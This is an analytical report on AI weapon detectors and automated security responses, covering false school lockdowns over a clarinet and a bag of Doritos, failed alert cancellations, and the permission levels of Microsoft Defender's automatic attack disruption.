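American rules on this come mainly from the Life Safety Code of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a standards body. iDigHardware's *Decoded NFPA 3000* (2018) sets out the code's requirements for doors that people use to get out. People inside must be able to release the door with one movement, without a key, a tool or special knowledge, and the release must be 34 to 48 inches (86 to 122 centimetres) above the floor. A teacher must also be able to lock a classroom door from the inside without opening it, to avoid stepping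 into the corridor. Someone outside with a key or other credential must be able to unlock it, because otherwise an attacker could shut himself in with a class.

After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, a state commission recommended classroom doors that lock from inside and outer doors that can seal the whole perimeter. NFPA (2024) published a proposal that cites both recommendations. A computer can lock the outer doors when a lockdown is signalled, but if the classroom locks are mechanical, teachers have to hear the signal and turn the locks themselves. When the lockdown is cancelled, the outer doors can unlock in a moment, but each teacher has to hear the all-clear and believe it before unlocking the classroom.

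NFPA material on building security lists systems that release locked doors when a fire alarm goes off, so someone who pulls an alarm during a lockdown may open doors that the command has just locked. It also lists "fail-safe" locks, which open when the power fails, and "fail-secure" locks, which stay locked. A control room therefore needs sensors that report the real state of each door, for the same reason that SAPIENT's cameras have to acknowledge their tasks.

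### What NFPA 3000 leaves open

NFPA also has a standard for such attacks, NFPA 3000, which it began after the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando and released in May 2018. The standard covers preparation, response and recovery, and FacilitiesNet's *Emergency Preparedness Requirements in NFPA 3000* describes the original release as voluntary. A building's plan has to identify the exits and the rooms that people can lock, and include procedures for locking doors from the inside. The standard also covers warning occupants and holding drills.

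The NFPA standard does not specify how a lockdown should start. Clause 1.2.1 of the 2021 edition, which NFPA (2022) reprinted alongside proposed changes, leaves "specific policies, tactics, and protocols" to the "authority having jurisdiction". NFPA defines that as whoever enforces a code or approves equipment and procedures, which could be an office outside the school. *Lockdown Procedures and AI* points out that, in practice, much of this falls to the school or its district. Someone there has to write down which alerts may act automatically, who can start a lockdown on each shift, what check comes first, and whether a doubtful alert should lock only the perimeter.

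A school can therefore follow the standard whether it lets a vendor's reviewer lock its doors or requires its own staff to look first. Because the standard allows either, the local plan is important in any investigation of a false lockdown. It should show whether the school had forbidden or requested what the system did.

### What happened at Lawton Chiles

The student had dressed as a military character from the film *Red One* for a Christmas-themed dress-up day at school. He wore camouflage and a tactical vest, according to the police report cited in WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County school on lockdown*. He walked along a hallway holding his clarinet to his shoulder like a rifle, and ZeroEyes' software flagged it.

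In The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo said the student in the picture seemed to be aiming at a door and strongly resembled a shooter about to act. The alert police received described a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon pointed down the hallway. The school went into "Code Red", its term for a lockdown, and police arrived within minutes.

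An officer searched classrooms but found no gunman and heard no commotion. Dispatchers then told the officer that, on closer review, the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer went to the band room, where students were hiding, and found the student and the clarinet. The student said he hadn't realised he was holding it in a way that would set off an alert, and police took no further action.

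Sources differ on what the dispatchers had reviewed. The Washington Post writes that it was the image ZeroEyes had flagged, while WKMG refers to the school's security cameras. If the Post is right, a calmer look at the same picture was enough to raise the correct doubt, and a longer review might have led the reviewer to the same doubt. If WKMG is right, the dispatchers may have needed footage that the reviewer did not have, and a replay of the kind VOLT offers might solve that problem.

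### Who started the lockdown

Public accounts differ on who or what made the decision. On the day of the lockdown, WKMG's *Student holding instrument like a gun prompts automated system* (2025) reported that an automated system had issued the Code Red, and quoted the principal, Melissa Laudani, and the police. A week later, Wilkins described in *Clarion Call* an automatic lockdown that left the school's administrators no choice. ZeroEyes and a parent, Kylee Ciullo, emphasised the human review.

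| Who gave the account | What started the lockdown |
|---|---|
| Laudani, writing to families | The student's way of holding the instrument "triggered the Code Red to activate", after a mention of the automated system |
| Oviedo police | The Code Red was "a precaution"; the statement names nobody who started it |
| Wilkins | An automatic Code Red that followed the alert |
| ZeroEyes | Trained employees review alerts before the company sends them |
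| Ciullo | A professional thought the threat serious enough for a lockdown |

These accounts can all be true. A reviewer at ZeroEyes may have confirmed the picture, and the confirmation may have started the Code Red with no further decision at the school. That would fit Laudani's letter best. But somebody at the school or in the police may instead have received the alert and started the lockdown by hand, in which case Laudani's wording was imprecise.

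People in the same district do seem able to start a lockdown. In an earlier incident at Winter Springs High School, two students had what looked like a green water gun. According to FOX 35's *5 Central Florida schools impacted by lockdowns, threats in 2 days*, the Code Red came after administrators and police learned of a weapon on campus.

These accounts do not give the detector's confidence score at Lawton Chiles, how long the reviewer looked, or how much time passed between the confirmation and the Code Red. They also leave open whether anyone at the school could have cancelled it. The district declined to comment to The Washington Post, although the superintendent told Ciullo that the safety system had worked as intended. Parents would probably want to know if the system was meant to let a vendor's employee lock down a school without the agreement of anyone there.

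### Why reviewers approve

Alaimo denies that ZeroEyes made an error and says that sending police was better than not sending them. That position is reasonable if the reviewer has only the picture to go on. A person in camouflage who seems to be aiming a long object at a door inside a school might well be an attacker, and a reviewer cannot wait for proof.

Chad Marlow, who studies school security at the American Civil Liberties Union, objects to the conditions of the review. He told The Washington Post that people who get an alert that software has detected a gun, and that seconds may be critical, will err on the side of calling the object a weapon. Reviewers at ZeroEyes see every picture as part of such an alert, on a screen that is blank until the software detects something. Experiments on automation bias, covered in a later section, give some reason to take his worry seriously.

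Alaimo and Marlow agree about what reviewers will do. Alaimo said that superintendents and police chiefs want the alert if there is "a fraction of a doubt", and Marlow expects reviewers to send it in those cases. They disagree about whether this is a good policy, which depends on how much harm each of the two possible errors would do.

Let *p* be the probability that the gun is real, *M* the harm of rejecting a real gun and *F* the harm of a false lockdown. If the reviewer can only approve or reject, approving does less harm on average when

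*p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M).*

Suppose missing a gunman is 10,000 times as bad as a false lockdown. The reviewer should then approve any alert with more than about a 0.01% chance of being real. In the invented camera network from the first section, about 0.1% of alerts were real, ten times that threshold. A reviewer who followed the rule would therefore approve alerts by default, and would reject one only if the picture made a gun extremely unlikely. A clear view of a clarinet would justify rejecting the alert, but a blurred view would not.

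The rule leaves out the option of looking for longer. Suppose that 10 more seconds would let the reviewer reject 90% of the false alerts and none of the real ones, and that the delay adds harm equal to 5% of *M* when there is a gunman. Among 1,000 alerts with one real gun, the longer look prevents about 900 false lockdowns, while the delay in responding to the real gun does as much harm as 500 false lockdowns. The longer look is therefore worth it, even though approving every alert would be far better than rejecting every alert.

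Small changes can reverse this result. The longer look would do more harm than good if it also led the reviewer to reject one real gun in 20, or if 10 seconds of delay did half the harm of a missed gunman, which is as much as 5,000 false lockdowns. These numbers are made up, and no vendor can measure *M* against *F* precisely. Even so, "better safe than sorry" does not seem enough to justify approving an alert at once. It justifies caution about rejecting one, but whether there is time for another look depends on what an attacker does in those seconds.

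The reviewer's employer may also weigh the errors differently than the school does. A false lockdown mostly harms students, whereas a missed gun can get the vendor sued. In 2026, a survivor of a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville sued Omnilert and the company that installed its detector there, as Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports. False alarms can lose a vendor customers, but a vendor that has just read about this lawsuit is unlikely to tell its reviewers to slow down.

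### Seventeen seconds at Antioch

The Antioch shooting on 22 January 2025 is a hard test of the argument for speed. A 17-year-old student went from a restroom to the nearby cafeteria, where he fired 10 shots within 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. Omnilert's detector was running at the school but raised no alert.

Explanations for this differ slightly. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the weapon was not visible because of where the shooter and the gun were. According to a CNN report cited by The Washington Post, the shooter was too far from the cameras. Blake Mitchell, Omnilert's marketing chief, told Undark that there were cameras at the location, but that the shooter did not brandish the gun in view of any that were "running visual gun detection". Mitchell added that the company now recommends running detection on every eligible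 camera where feasible. His account leaves open the possibility that a camera had a view of the gun but the school had not connected it to the software.

Even a perfect detector would have had very little time. If the shots were evenly spaced, three came in the first five seconds, which is about the fastest time Omnilert advertises for its chain. The announcement would then have begun, and people would have needed several more seconds to understand it and move. Locking other doors would not have protected anyone in the cafeteria, because the attacker was already there.

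In a shooting this short, a detector can help much only if it finds the gun before the first shot. An attacker who carries a rifle openly across a car park may give a minute's warning. One who hides a pistol until reaching the victims gives none, and schools do not put cameras in restrooms. Reviewing the picture three seconds faster could save lives in the case of the rifle, but a minute's warning also leaves enough time for a second look.

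Detectors do find some guns. SecurityInfoWatch reports that Nashville's schools installed "similar" systems across the district after the shooting, and that these had found at least six guns by March 2026. It does not say whether the systems analyze camera images or scan people at the entrance, where a scanner could find concealed guns that a camera would miss. ZeroEyes counts more than 1,000 detections, but according to its statement to Undark, that total includes fake guns. Neither figure measures how many shootings the systems prevented.

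David Riedman, who runs a database of American school shootings, doubts that schools need faster notice, and told Ars Technica he had never seen a school shooting without notification. Riedman worked briefly for ZeroEyes in 2023 and was terminated, so his criticism may reflect some bad feeling. His point about notice is still fair at Antioch, where everybody in the cafeteria could hear the shots.

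### What a simulation can show

Because there is so little evidence from real attacks, Dai, Singh and Zhang (2024), in *A Multi-agent Simulation for the Mass School Shootings*, tried to estimate the benefit of a detection system by simulating students, a shooter and a police officer moving through three floor plans. They varied the number of students from 50 to 200 and the length of the attack from six to nine minutes, which made 48 combinations, and compared the results with and without the system.

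In the main example, with 100 students and a six-minute attack, the system reduced the share of students who became casualties from 24.0% to 12.2% and raised the share who got out of the building from 16.6% to 66.6%. The casualty result was the most favourable of the 12 six-minute comparisons. With 150 students on another floor plan, casualties fell only from 23.6% to 22.1%. Across all attack lengths, casualties fell by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the floor plan.

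The benefit comes almost entirely from how the model assumes students learn of the attack. With the system, every student knows about the attack and the shooter's location after the first shot. Without it, students out of earshot carry on as before for up to nine minutes, and no teacher makes an announcement or anyone sends a text message. A prompt loudspeaker announcement would presumably produce much of the same improvement in this model, so the results are better evidence for telling everyone quickly than for buying a gun detector.

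The simulated system also differs from the one at Lawton Chiles. It reacts to a shot, whereas ZeroEyes looks for a gun before anyone fires. After its warning, most students run out of the building and only those near the shooter hide, so the model does not test a lockdown. It also has no reviewer and no false alarms. A simulation like this can show what follows if a warning is instant and always correct, and it can help a school compare floor plans or decide whether people should run or hide. It does not measure how often the warning will be correct. The simulated attacks also last at least 20 times as long as the one at Antioch.

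### The harm of a false lockdown

A false lockdown does harm, though much less than a shooting. At Lawton Chiles, children hid while an officer searched for a man in camouflage with a rifle. There was no gunman, but one of the children matched the description except for the rifle. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warns that false reports are dangerous because armed police arrive expecting a shooter.

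Klinger also warns that repeated alarms can cause "alarm fatigue", in which people take each new one less seriously. In 2023, a high school in Clute, Texas, had already locked down because ZeroEyes wrongly reported a person with a rifle. If students and teachers come to expect false alarms, they may be slower to hide from a real gun, so a false lockdown can do some of its harm during the next real one. The earlier formula for approving alerts leaves out this harm because it treats each alert separately.

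Laudani also put some of the burden on the student by asking parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school. But the student had told the officer that he was unaware of how he was holding the clarinet. To avoid similar alerts, children in costume would have to learn which poses look dangerous to a camera, which seems a lot to expect of middle school students.

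These harms are difficult to compare with the benefits in Seminole County, the district that includes Lawton Chiles. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the district pays $250,000 for its ZeroEyes subscription, but that officials would not disclose whether the system had ever stopped a real threat and gave no figures on how many alerts were real. Without those figures, parents cannot work out how likely an alert is to be real, or tell whether the clarinet was a rare mistake or a typical one.

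### A school that switched its detector off

A school that loses confidence in a detector can withdraw it. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported in November that Hempfield Area High School had done so. Its detector, CurvePoint's Wi-AI, used small sensors near the entrances, rather than cameras, to measure how people and the things they carried changed Wi-Fi signals. The software looked for patterns that might indicate a concealed weapon and could alert staff by text, email or an on-screen display.

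Wi-AI had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, which might have let Wi-AI become its main security system, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said it was "not near 95%". Even 95% might have been too low. If that meant 5% of harmless students set off an alert, a school of 1,000 would have about 50 false alerts every morning.

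Hempfield, as an institution, revoked the system's permission to raise any alerts and went back to relying on the walk-through detectors it already had. Having those detectors made the decision fairly easy. It would be harder for a school that had removed its old detectors or built its emergency plan around the new system.

CurvePoint disputes that there was much to revoke. Its chief executive, Skip Smith, described Hempfield as a test site "rather than an operational deployment", and CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system* presents the decision as a delay. On this account, the school never gave Wi-AI operational authority and declined to do so after the test. Testing first may be the better way to handle a new detector, since the school could record the detector's errors before anyone depended on it.

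Two high schools in Pinellas County, Florida, stopped using a different detector in April 2026, 10 days into a trial. It scanned students at the entrance, and laptops, scissors and metal water bottles set it off. Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas school leaders to give update on weapons detection system* attributes the early end to complaints about long lines and false alarms. But the superintendent, Kevin Hendrick, said the reason was to avoid disrupting exams, according to FOX 13's *Pinellas County high schools halt weapon detector pilot program*. Students also said the detectors were sometimes off to keep the lines moving. If so, staff had been informally revoking the system's authority without telling the parents who thought it was on.

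In both places, the errors were easy to notice because they involved ordinary belongings and, in Pinellas, held up a line of students every morning. Errors by a camera-based detector are harder for a district to notice because the vendor's reviewers remove most false alerts before the school hears of them. The software could be wrong very often without the school knowing how much depends on the reviewers. Before giving such a system control of its doors, a school could ask the vendor how many alerts its reviewers reject and how long they usually look at each one.

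## A cancelled gun alert that still brought armed police

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. School safety officials cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but armed police still arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation and handcuffed four students. Unlike a principal with only two seconds to stop a lockdown, these officials had plenty of time to act. Their cancellation failed because it closed the alert in the software without stopping other people from acting on it.

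After several people complained about the software, Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and sent the district a report in November 2025. On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board, the school's principal, the district's safety director and several police officers. No court has yet ruled on their claims.

### From 7:04 to 7:23

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting with three friends for a ride home after football practice. Their coach had given him the Doritos. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except the 7:21 dispatch time, which is from the students' complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

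| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Dispatchers send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Omnilert's reviewers had approved the picture before it went out. In The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, Omnilert's Blake Mitchell blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it, and said the object still looks like a gun to most people. When police showed Allen the picture, he thought it looked like a bag of chips. The Banner reported that the inspector general concluded the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. According to the complaint,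 the three officials who cancelled the alert recognised the bag.

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) gives the students' account of what followed. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer later thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem." The police department said its officers had responded appropriately to the information they had.

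The first section's condition for a useful veto helps to locate the failure. The veto window lasted about 19 minutes, from the alert until the police arrived. The officials took two minutes to notice the alert, understand it and decide to cancel it. That left about 17 minutes for the last term in the condition, the time the command needs to take effect. The command cancelled the alert in the software at once but never stopped the police response.

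### Three people could cancel, but fifteen had the alert

Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to the inspector general. Under the district's procedure, only trained staff in its Department of School Safety review an alert. If they validate it, they call the police, and if they cancel it, nothing more should happen. Other administrators and staff receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes".

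All 15 people received the alert before the officials had decided anything, although the process looks like human-in-the-loop control. The complaint says the district had configured the software to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's reviewers approved an alert. However, CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reported that Myriam Rogers, then the superintendent, said a person has to verify a threat before police can respond.

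If the alert had gone only to the officials, the police would have stayed away unless the officials called them. Because 15 people received it early, any of them could call the police, and the officials had to stop a response rather than approve one. The district seems to have made this change unintentionally.

The principal, Kate Smith, took this second route to the police. According to the complaint, she sent a screenshot of the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. He called the precinct because it was after school hours. Police then responded to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", according to the district's timeline.

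Smith may have expressed less certainty in her own message. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, reports that she asked the officer to involve police but wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. If so, her doubt was lost before the police set out. Armed officers would probably still have approached a possible weapon cautiously, but they might have looked at the picture first. The lawsuit claims that they had the picture but did not look at it beforehand.

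The inspector general also warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once police become involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. Staff can cancel an alert in Omnilert's software, but they have to contact the police separately to stop a patrol car. According to the district's timeline, nobody took any further action in the software after 7:06. At 7:22, when the police were a minute away, the record would still have shown a correctly cancelled alert.

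### Did the principal override the cancellation?

According to WMAR-2 News, the lawsuit says that Smith "overrode" the cancellation. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, asked whether she had the authority to do that. Someone normally has to know about a cancellation to override it, but the inspector general found that Smith had not seen this one.

Smith told investigators that she opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came in a separate text, which the inspector general concluded someone could overlook while zooming in on the student's hand on a phone. Smith said she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken with police, who told her that officers had already cleared the school grounds.

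This explanation works best if the cancellation arrived while she was looking at the image. But officials cancelled the alert by 7:06, and she did not contact the officer until 7:17. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the complaint, she opened the original alert more than 10 minutes after the cancellation. If so, the second text was probably already on her phone, and zooming in is a weaker explanation for why she missed it. She may have gone straight from an old notification to the video. Records from her phone and Omnilert could show when she opened each message, which would help a court more than the choice of the word "overrode".

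The complaint also quotes texts from after the search, in which the officer told Smith that the object was a bag of chips and she replied, "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking". The students' lawyers cite this exchange among the officials' failings, and it is hard not to share some of their anger. But "thanks for checking" sounds more like a reply from someone who had asked for a second opinion than from someone who had knowingly reversed a decision. This is weak evidence, since people write carelessly in texts.

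It is also unclear whether Smith knew the procedure. UA.News reports that, according to the inspector general, she had received no training on Omnilert. The Banner's account of the same investigation is less definite. Officials told investigators that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but they produced no attendance logs to confirm it. The district's spokesperson said at first that Smith had followed protocol by contacting the school's officer, but clarified later that week that administrators should work directly with the central security office. A principal with only a few minutes to act could easily make the same mistake that the spokesperson made with a few days to check.

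### A 90% score and a 1% record

According to the complaint, the alert had a confidence score of 90%. The inspector general found that the district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required them to contact the police. These figures measure different things, but comparing them gives some idea of how informative the score could have been.

Suppose staff receive 1,000 alerts and 10 of them need the police, slightly more than the inspector general's figure allows. If a score of 90% meant a 90% chance that an alert needed the police, at most 11 alerts could have scored that high, because 90% of 11 is about 10. So either Allen's bag of Doritos was one of very few alerts to score that high, or 90% was far too high an estimate of that chance.

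The second explanation seems more likely, because even a score that is well calibrated on test pictures can be far too high at a real site. The district could check this by counting how many alerts with scores near 90% its staff had cancelled and how many they had validated. A few dozen cancelled alerts and hardly any validated ones would show that the score was too high.

Some reports overstate the inspector general's figure. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* says the inspector general found that 99% of alerts were false positives, and WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit makes a similar claim. But an alert that did not need the police was not necessarily false. The software might correctly detect the pistol on a school police officer's belt. It might also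 detect a toy gun, which is a false alarm if only firearms count, but a school might still want to know about it.

The number of false positives can depend heavily on how they are defined. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses Omnilert too, and its school security director, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner in 2025 that the district had had no false positives. He also described contacting parents when an alert turned out to be a student playing with a toy weapon. Presumably he counts those alerts as correct. A stricter definition would count them as false, so comparing his zero with the lawsuit's 99% does not show how much better the software works in Charles County.

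The inspector general's figure is more useful than a count of false positives for deciding whether to send armed officers. A real gun held by someone who shouldn't have it would presumably always need the police, so if staff judged the alerts correctly, fewer than 1% of them involved such a gun. That is about ten times the share in the invented camera network from the first section, but it is much too low for an unconfirmed alert to justify pointing guns at anyone.

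Engel told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. Spread over the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted, that is one per camera every two years or slightly more. The software can seem very reliable at any single camera and still interrupt the central safety office a dozen times a day. If Omnilert's reviewers approved all of these alerts first, as they approved Allen's, they let through many pictures that need no police. That would fit Omnilert's stated policy of forwarding anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real gun is "the worst possible outcome".

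The inspector general also considered complaints that the software targeted students of colour and found no bias, reasoning that it looks at objects and does not take race or gender into account. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. Even software that ignores race can make more mistakes about some groups, for example if it is worse at distinguishing a dark object from a dark hand in poor light. A better test would compare how often students of different races set off false alerts. Testing the software could not answer Davis's other question, which was whether Smith would have contacted the authorities if the students had been white.

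### What a working cancellation needs

Omnilert told WMAR-2 News in 2026 that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The Kenwood alert did stay cancelled in the software, but armed police still came, so a cancellation has to do more than change a record.

First, everyone who looks at an alert should see its current status. Smith could watch the video and enlarge the picture without seeing that officials had cancelled the alert, because that information was in another message. The word "cancelled" should have stayed across the top of the screen however far she zoomed in. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone views an alert in the same format. This would help if the app keeps the status visible next to the picture, but would achieve little if the app still shows them in two separate messages.

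Screenshots are harder to deal with because they don't update. The one Smith sent would have looked the same at 7:17 as at 7:04. Omnilert could print a warning on every image, with the time and a short code for looking up the current status. The school's officer would then have had a reason to check, even if Smith had not.

The cancellation also has to reach everyone who received the alert. Omnilert and the complaint agree that the Kenwood cancellation went to all the original recipients, but by 7:21 the alert had spread beyond them. Dispatchers had heard about it by phone, and according to Simpson's report of the complaint, the officers they sent had not seen the cancellation. Software cannot track an alert passed on by screenshot or phone call, so whoever passes it on also has to pass on the cancellation, and they can do that only if they have seen it.

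The sender therefore needs confirmation that people have read the cancellation. According to the complaint, Smith did not acknowledge hers. If the safety office had required a reply and noticed at 7:08 that hers was missing, someone could have phoned her nine minutes before she contacted the officer.

Confirmation gets harder as the list gets longer. Suppose each recipient has a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation in time, independently of the others. The chance that all 15 notice it is

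*0.95^15 ≈ 0.46,*

so more than half of all cancellations would leave at least one person who still believed in the gun. Most of those people would do nothing, but each is a potential second call to the police. Asking everyone to press a button would catch some of them. On Engel's figure, though, anyone who received every alert in the county would have to press it about 12 times a day, and might soon do it without reading.

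The last requirement is to check the alert's status before police set out. About four minutes passed between Smith's report and the dispatch, enough time for the school's officer or a dispatcher to call the safety office. The information was also available inside the police department, since one of the three people who cancelled the alert was a police sergeant. This check would probably have prevented the armed response whether Smith missed the cancellation or deliberately ignored it, so it seems the most valuable of the four.

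It should not be an absolute barrier, however, because officials could cancel an alert about a real gun by mistake, and a teacher who then saw the gun would need the police at once. The test should be whether the caller has new evidence, such as having seen a gun. Smith had only the images from an alert that three officials had already rejected.

A dispatcher could ask, "Did you see the gun yourself, or did you get an alert?" If the caller had only an alert, the dispatcher would look up its status. If it had been cancelled, the dispatcher would call the safety office before sending anyone. If nobody answered within, say, 30 seconds, the dispatcher would send officers and tell them about the cancellation. The call would delay officers by at most half a minute if somebody had wrongly cancelled an alert about a real gun. It would help only if somebody answered, and Smith told investigators that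 she had tried to contact safety staff herself, apparently without success.

### Sending alerts to fewer people

In Charles County, alerts go only to the security team, which reviews them before involving police. "Principals are not security experts," Stoddard told The Banner, and he argued that limiting the number of people who see an alert prevents miscommunication. His team still sends principals a picture of the student and asks who it is, without making them handle the emergency.

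This would have removed the route that Smith used, because she would not have received an unreviewed alert. It would also make the other requirements easier to meet. With three recipients instead of 15, and the same 95% chance that each notices a cancellation, the chance that at least one misses it falls from about 54% to 14%. But fewer people could respond if the security team were slow or unavailable. At Kenwood, the responsible officials dealt with the alert within two minutes at seven in the evening, so the extra recipients did not help that night.

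Charles County's experience is limited evidence that its approach works. Stoddard was describing his own programme, and Baltimore County's spokesperson said her district serves far more students. Charles County also planned its original system for outdoor cameras only, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Charles County Public Schools to Incorporate AI Visual Gun Detection Technology* (2023), so it probably had fewer alerts to handle. But the Kenwood students were also outdoors, so a bag of Doritos could presumably trigger a false alert in Charles County too.

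Charles County is still pursuing AI gun detection. In 2026 it secured $430,000 for weapons detection, including AI software, and for community safety programmes, after two incidents in which students at one high school had handguns, according to The BayNet's *Charles County Schools Secure $430K For Metal Detectors, AI Gun Detection*. More software will probably mean more alerts, which would be harder for a small security team to handle.

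Maryland's inspector general recommended that Baltimore County review how many people receive alerts, but did not tell it to copy its neighbour. The other main recommendations were the move to the app and training twice a year for executive staff and police. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. It had already told administrators to take any concerns directly to its safety or school directors, and the police had agreed to remind school officers of the after-hours procedure.

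Training should make a call like Smith's less likely, but it depends on people remembering the procedure months later, in the evening, while looking at a picture of a possible gunman on their phone. A shorter list of recipients works even when people forget. None of the recommendations The Banner lists would require dispatchers to check an alert's status, although police training could include it.

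The students want a court to bar the district from using Omnilert until it has trained staff and police properly and has procedures that prevent responses to cancelled alerts. Such an order would stop the system from raising alerts at any school in the district, even about a real gun, so the risk would depend on how quickly the district could fix its procedures. Dispatchers could almost immediately start asking callers whether they had seen the gun themselves, but changes to Omnilert's messages would probably take longer.

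## Automatic isolation of computers and accounts

At Kenwood, officials could cancel the alert in the software, but the software had no control over the police. Acting before a person approves is easier to justify in computer security, because the software that cuts off a computer can usually reconnect it. Attackers also move so fast that waiting for a person can allow more damage. Microsoft's Defender, which protects a company's computers, email and user accounts, has a function based on this reasoning, called automatic attack disruption. It isolates a computer or disables an account without human approval, and a security analyst can reverse the action afterwards.

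### From scattered signals to a disabled account

Suppose an accounts clerk opens a malicious attachment. The email filter has logged the attachment, the clerk's laptop detects a program trying to copy passwords from memory, and the login server records that the clerk's account has just signed in to ten unfamiliar computers. According to Microsoft, Defender combines such signals into a single incident, works out which devices and accounts the attacker controls, and then acts on those.

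IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft Defender ora blocca automaticamente i PC compromessi* describes warning signs such as an account signing in abnormally, downloading attack tools or running PsExec, a program that administrators use to run commands on other machines. Each sign can raise the level of suspicion until Defender isolates the computer, so no single sign has to be conclusive. As with SAPIENT's sensors, this works best if the signs have independent causes, because an administrator making urgent repairs at night might produce several of them at once.

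Defender then chooses among several actions, of which these are the main ones:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Contain device | Blocks communication to and from a suspicious device |
| Isolate device | Cuts most of a device's network traffic but keeps its link to the security service |
| Contain user | Stops an account from being used on protected devices, without disabling the account itself |
| Disable user | Suspends the account |

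Automatic isolation is the newest of these automatic actions. Microsoft released it as a preview in May 2026, for employees' workstations only. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* explains that the isolation ends automatically after a set time, but an operator can end it sooner. The time limit helps an employee whose laptop Defender has isolated by mistake, even if no analyst notices the mistake. It would also reconnect a laptop that an attacker controls, if nobody has cleaned it by then.

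### What the 99% measures

Microsoft says that Defender maintains a confidence level of at least 99% for containment actions. Confidence here means the precision of its detectors, or positive predictive value, so at least 99 in 100 detections should be real attacks. This is much more informative than the 90% score on the Doritos alert. Microsoft calculates it from real use, so it reflects how rare attacks actually are. The company also tests new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them gradually.

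However, Microsoft also judges which detections were correct, using machine learning, signals from its other products and its own experts. If this review makes the same mistake as the detector, a wrongful action counts as a success. The figure also doesn't cover attacks that Defender misses.

Even 99% precision can leave many wrongful actions. Cyber Security News relays a claim that Defender disrupts about 35,000 incidents each month. If each counted as one action, 99% precision would allow up to 350 wrongful actions a month. The 35,000 figure needs some caution, since the same article credits Defender with a "300% decrease" in the likelihood of successful encryption, and no likelihood can fall by more than 100%.

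### What the analyst sees and can undo

This is level 7 on the ten-step scale of automation, because Defender acts and then informs the analyst. A yellow banner appears at the top of the incident's page, and a diagram of the attack shows which accounts Defender has disabled and which devices it has contained. Analysts who have subscribed to notifications also get an email. The analyst can undo either action by selecting the device or account in the diagram and choosing "release from containment" or "enable user", according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*.

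Deciding whether to release a contained user is harder than clicking the button to do it. Microsoft explains that analysts can search the logs for sign-ins and other activity that Defender blocked because it had contained a user. Repeated attempts to open the same spreadsheet at nine in the morning might come from an attacker or from a clerk who is trying to work.

A company can also undo an action accidentally. Some companies run a script that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. Microsoft warns that, during an attack, such a script could reactivate an account that Defender has disabled. The supervisor would then have to watch two automatic systems, one of which keeps reversing the other's actions.

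Reversals are a poor measure of errors. If an attacker has stolen a clerk's password, Defender is right to disable the account, and the analyst is right to enable it again once the clerk has a new password. Microsoft says security teams do this in most cases. In one example, 44% of the disabled accounts were still disabled two weeks later, which Microsoft takes as a sign that nobody needed them. That is plausible, since companies often forget to delete the accounts of people who have left. But an account could also stay disabled because its owner was on a long holiday or had given up trying to recover it.

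### Withdrawing the permission

Defender is allowed to act unless the customer withdraws permission. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* lists full automation as the default for organisations that joined Defender for Endpoint, the part of the product that protects devices, on or after 16 August 2020. Microsoft is still expanding what Defender may do by default. Its *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced "vulnerability shielding", which autonomously applies temporary protections to systems with known weaknesses during an attack. This feature is still in preview but is also on by default.

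Administrators can change the permission for a group of devices. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists five levels:

| Level | Defender's ordinary clean-up of threats |
|---|---|
| Full | Automatic |
| Semi, core folders | Needs approval only in core system folders |
| Semi, non-temp folders | Automatic only in temporary and download folders |
| Semi, all folders | Always needs approval |
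| No automated response | None |

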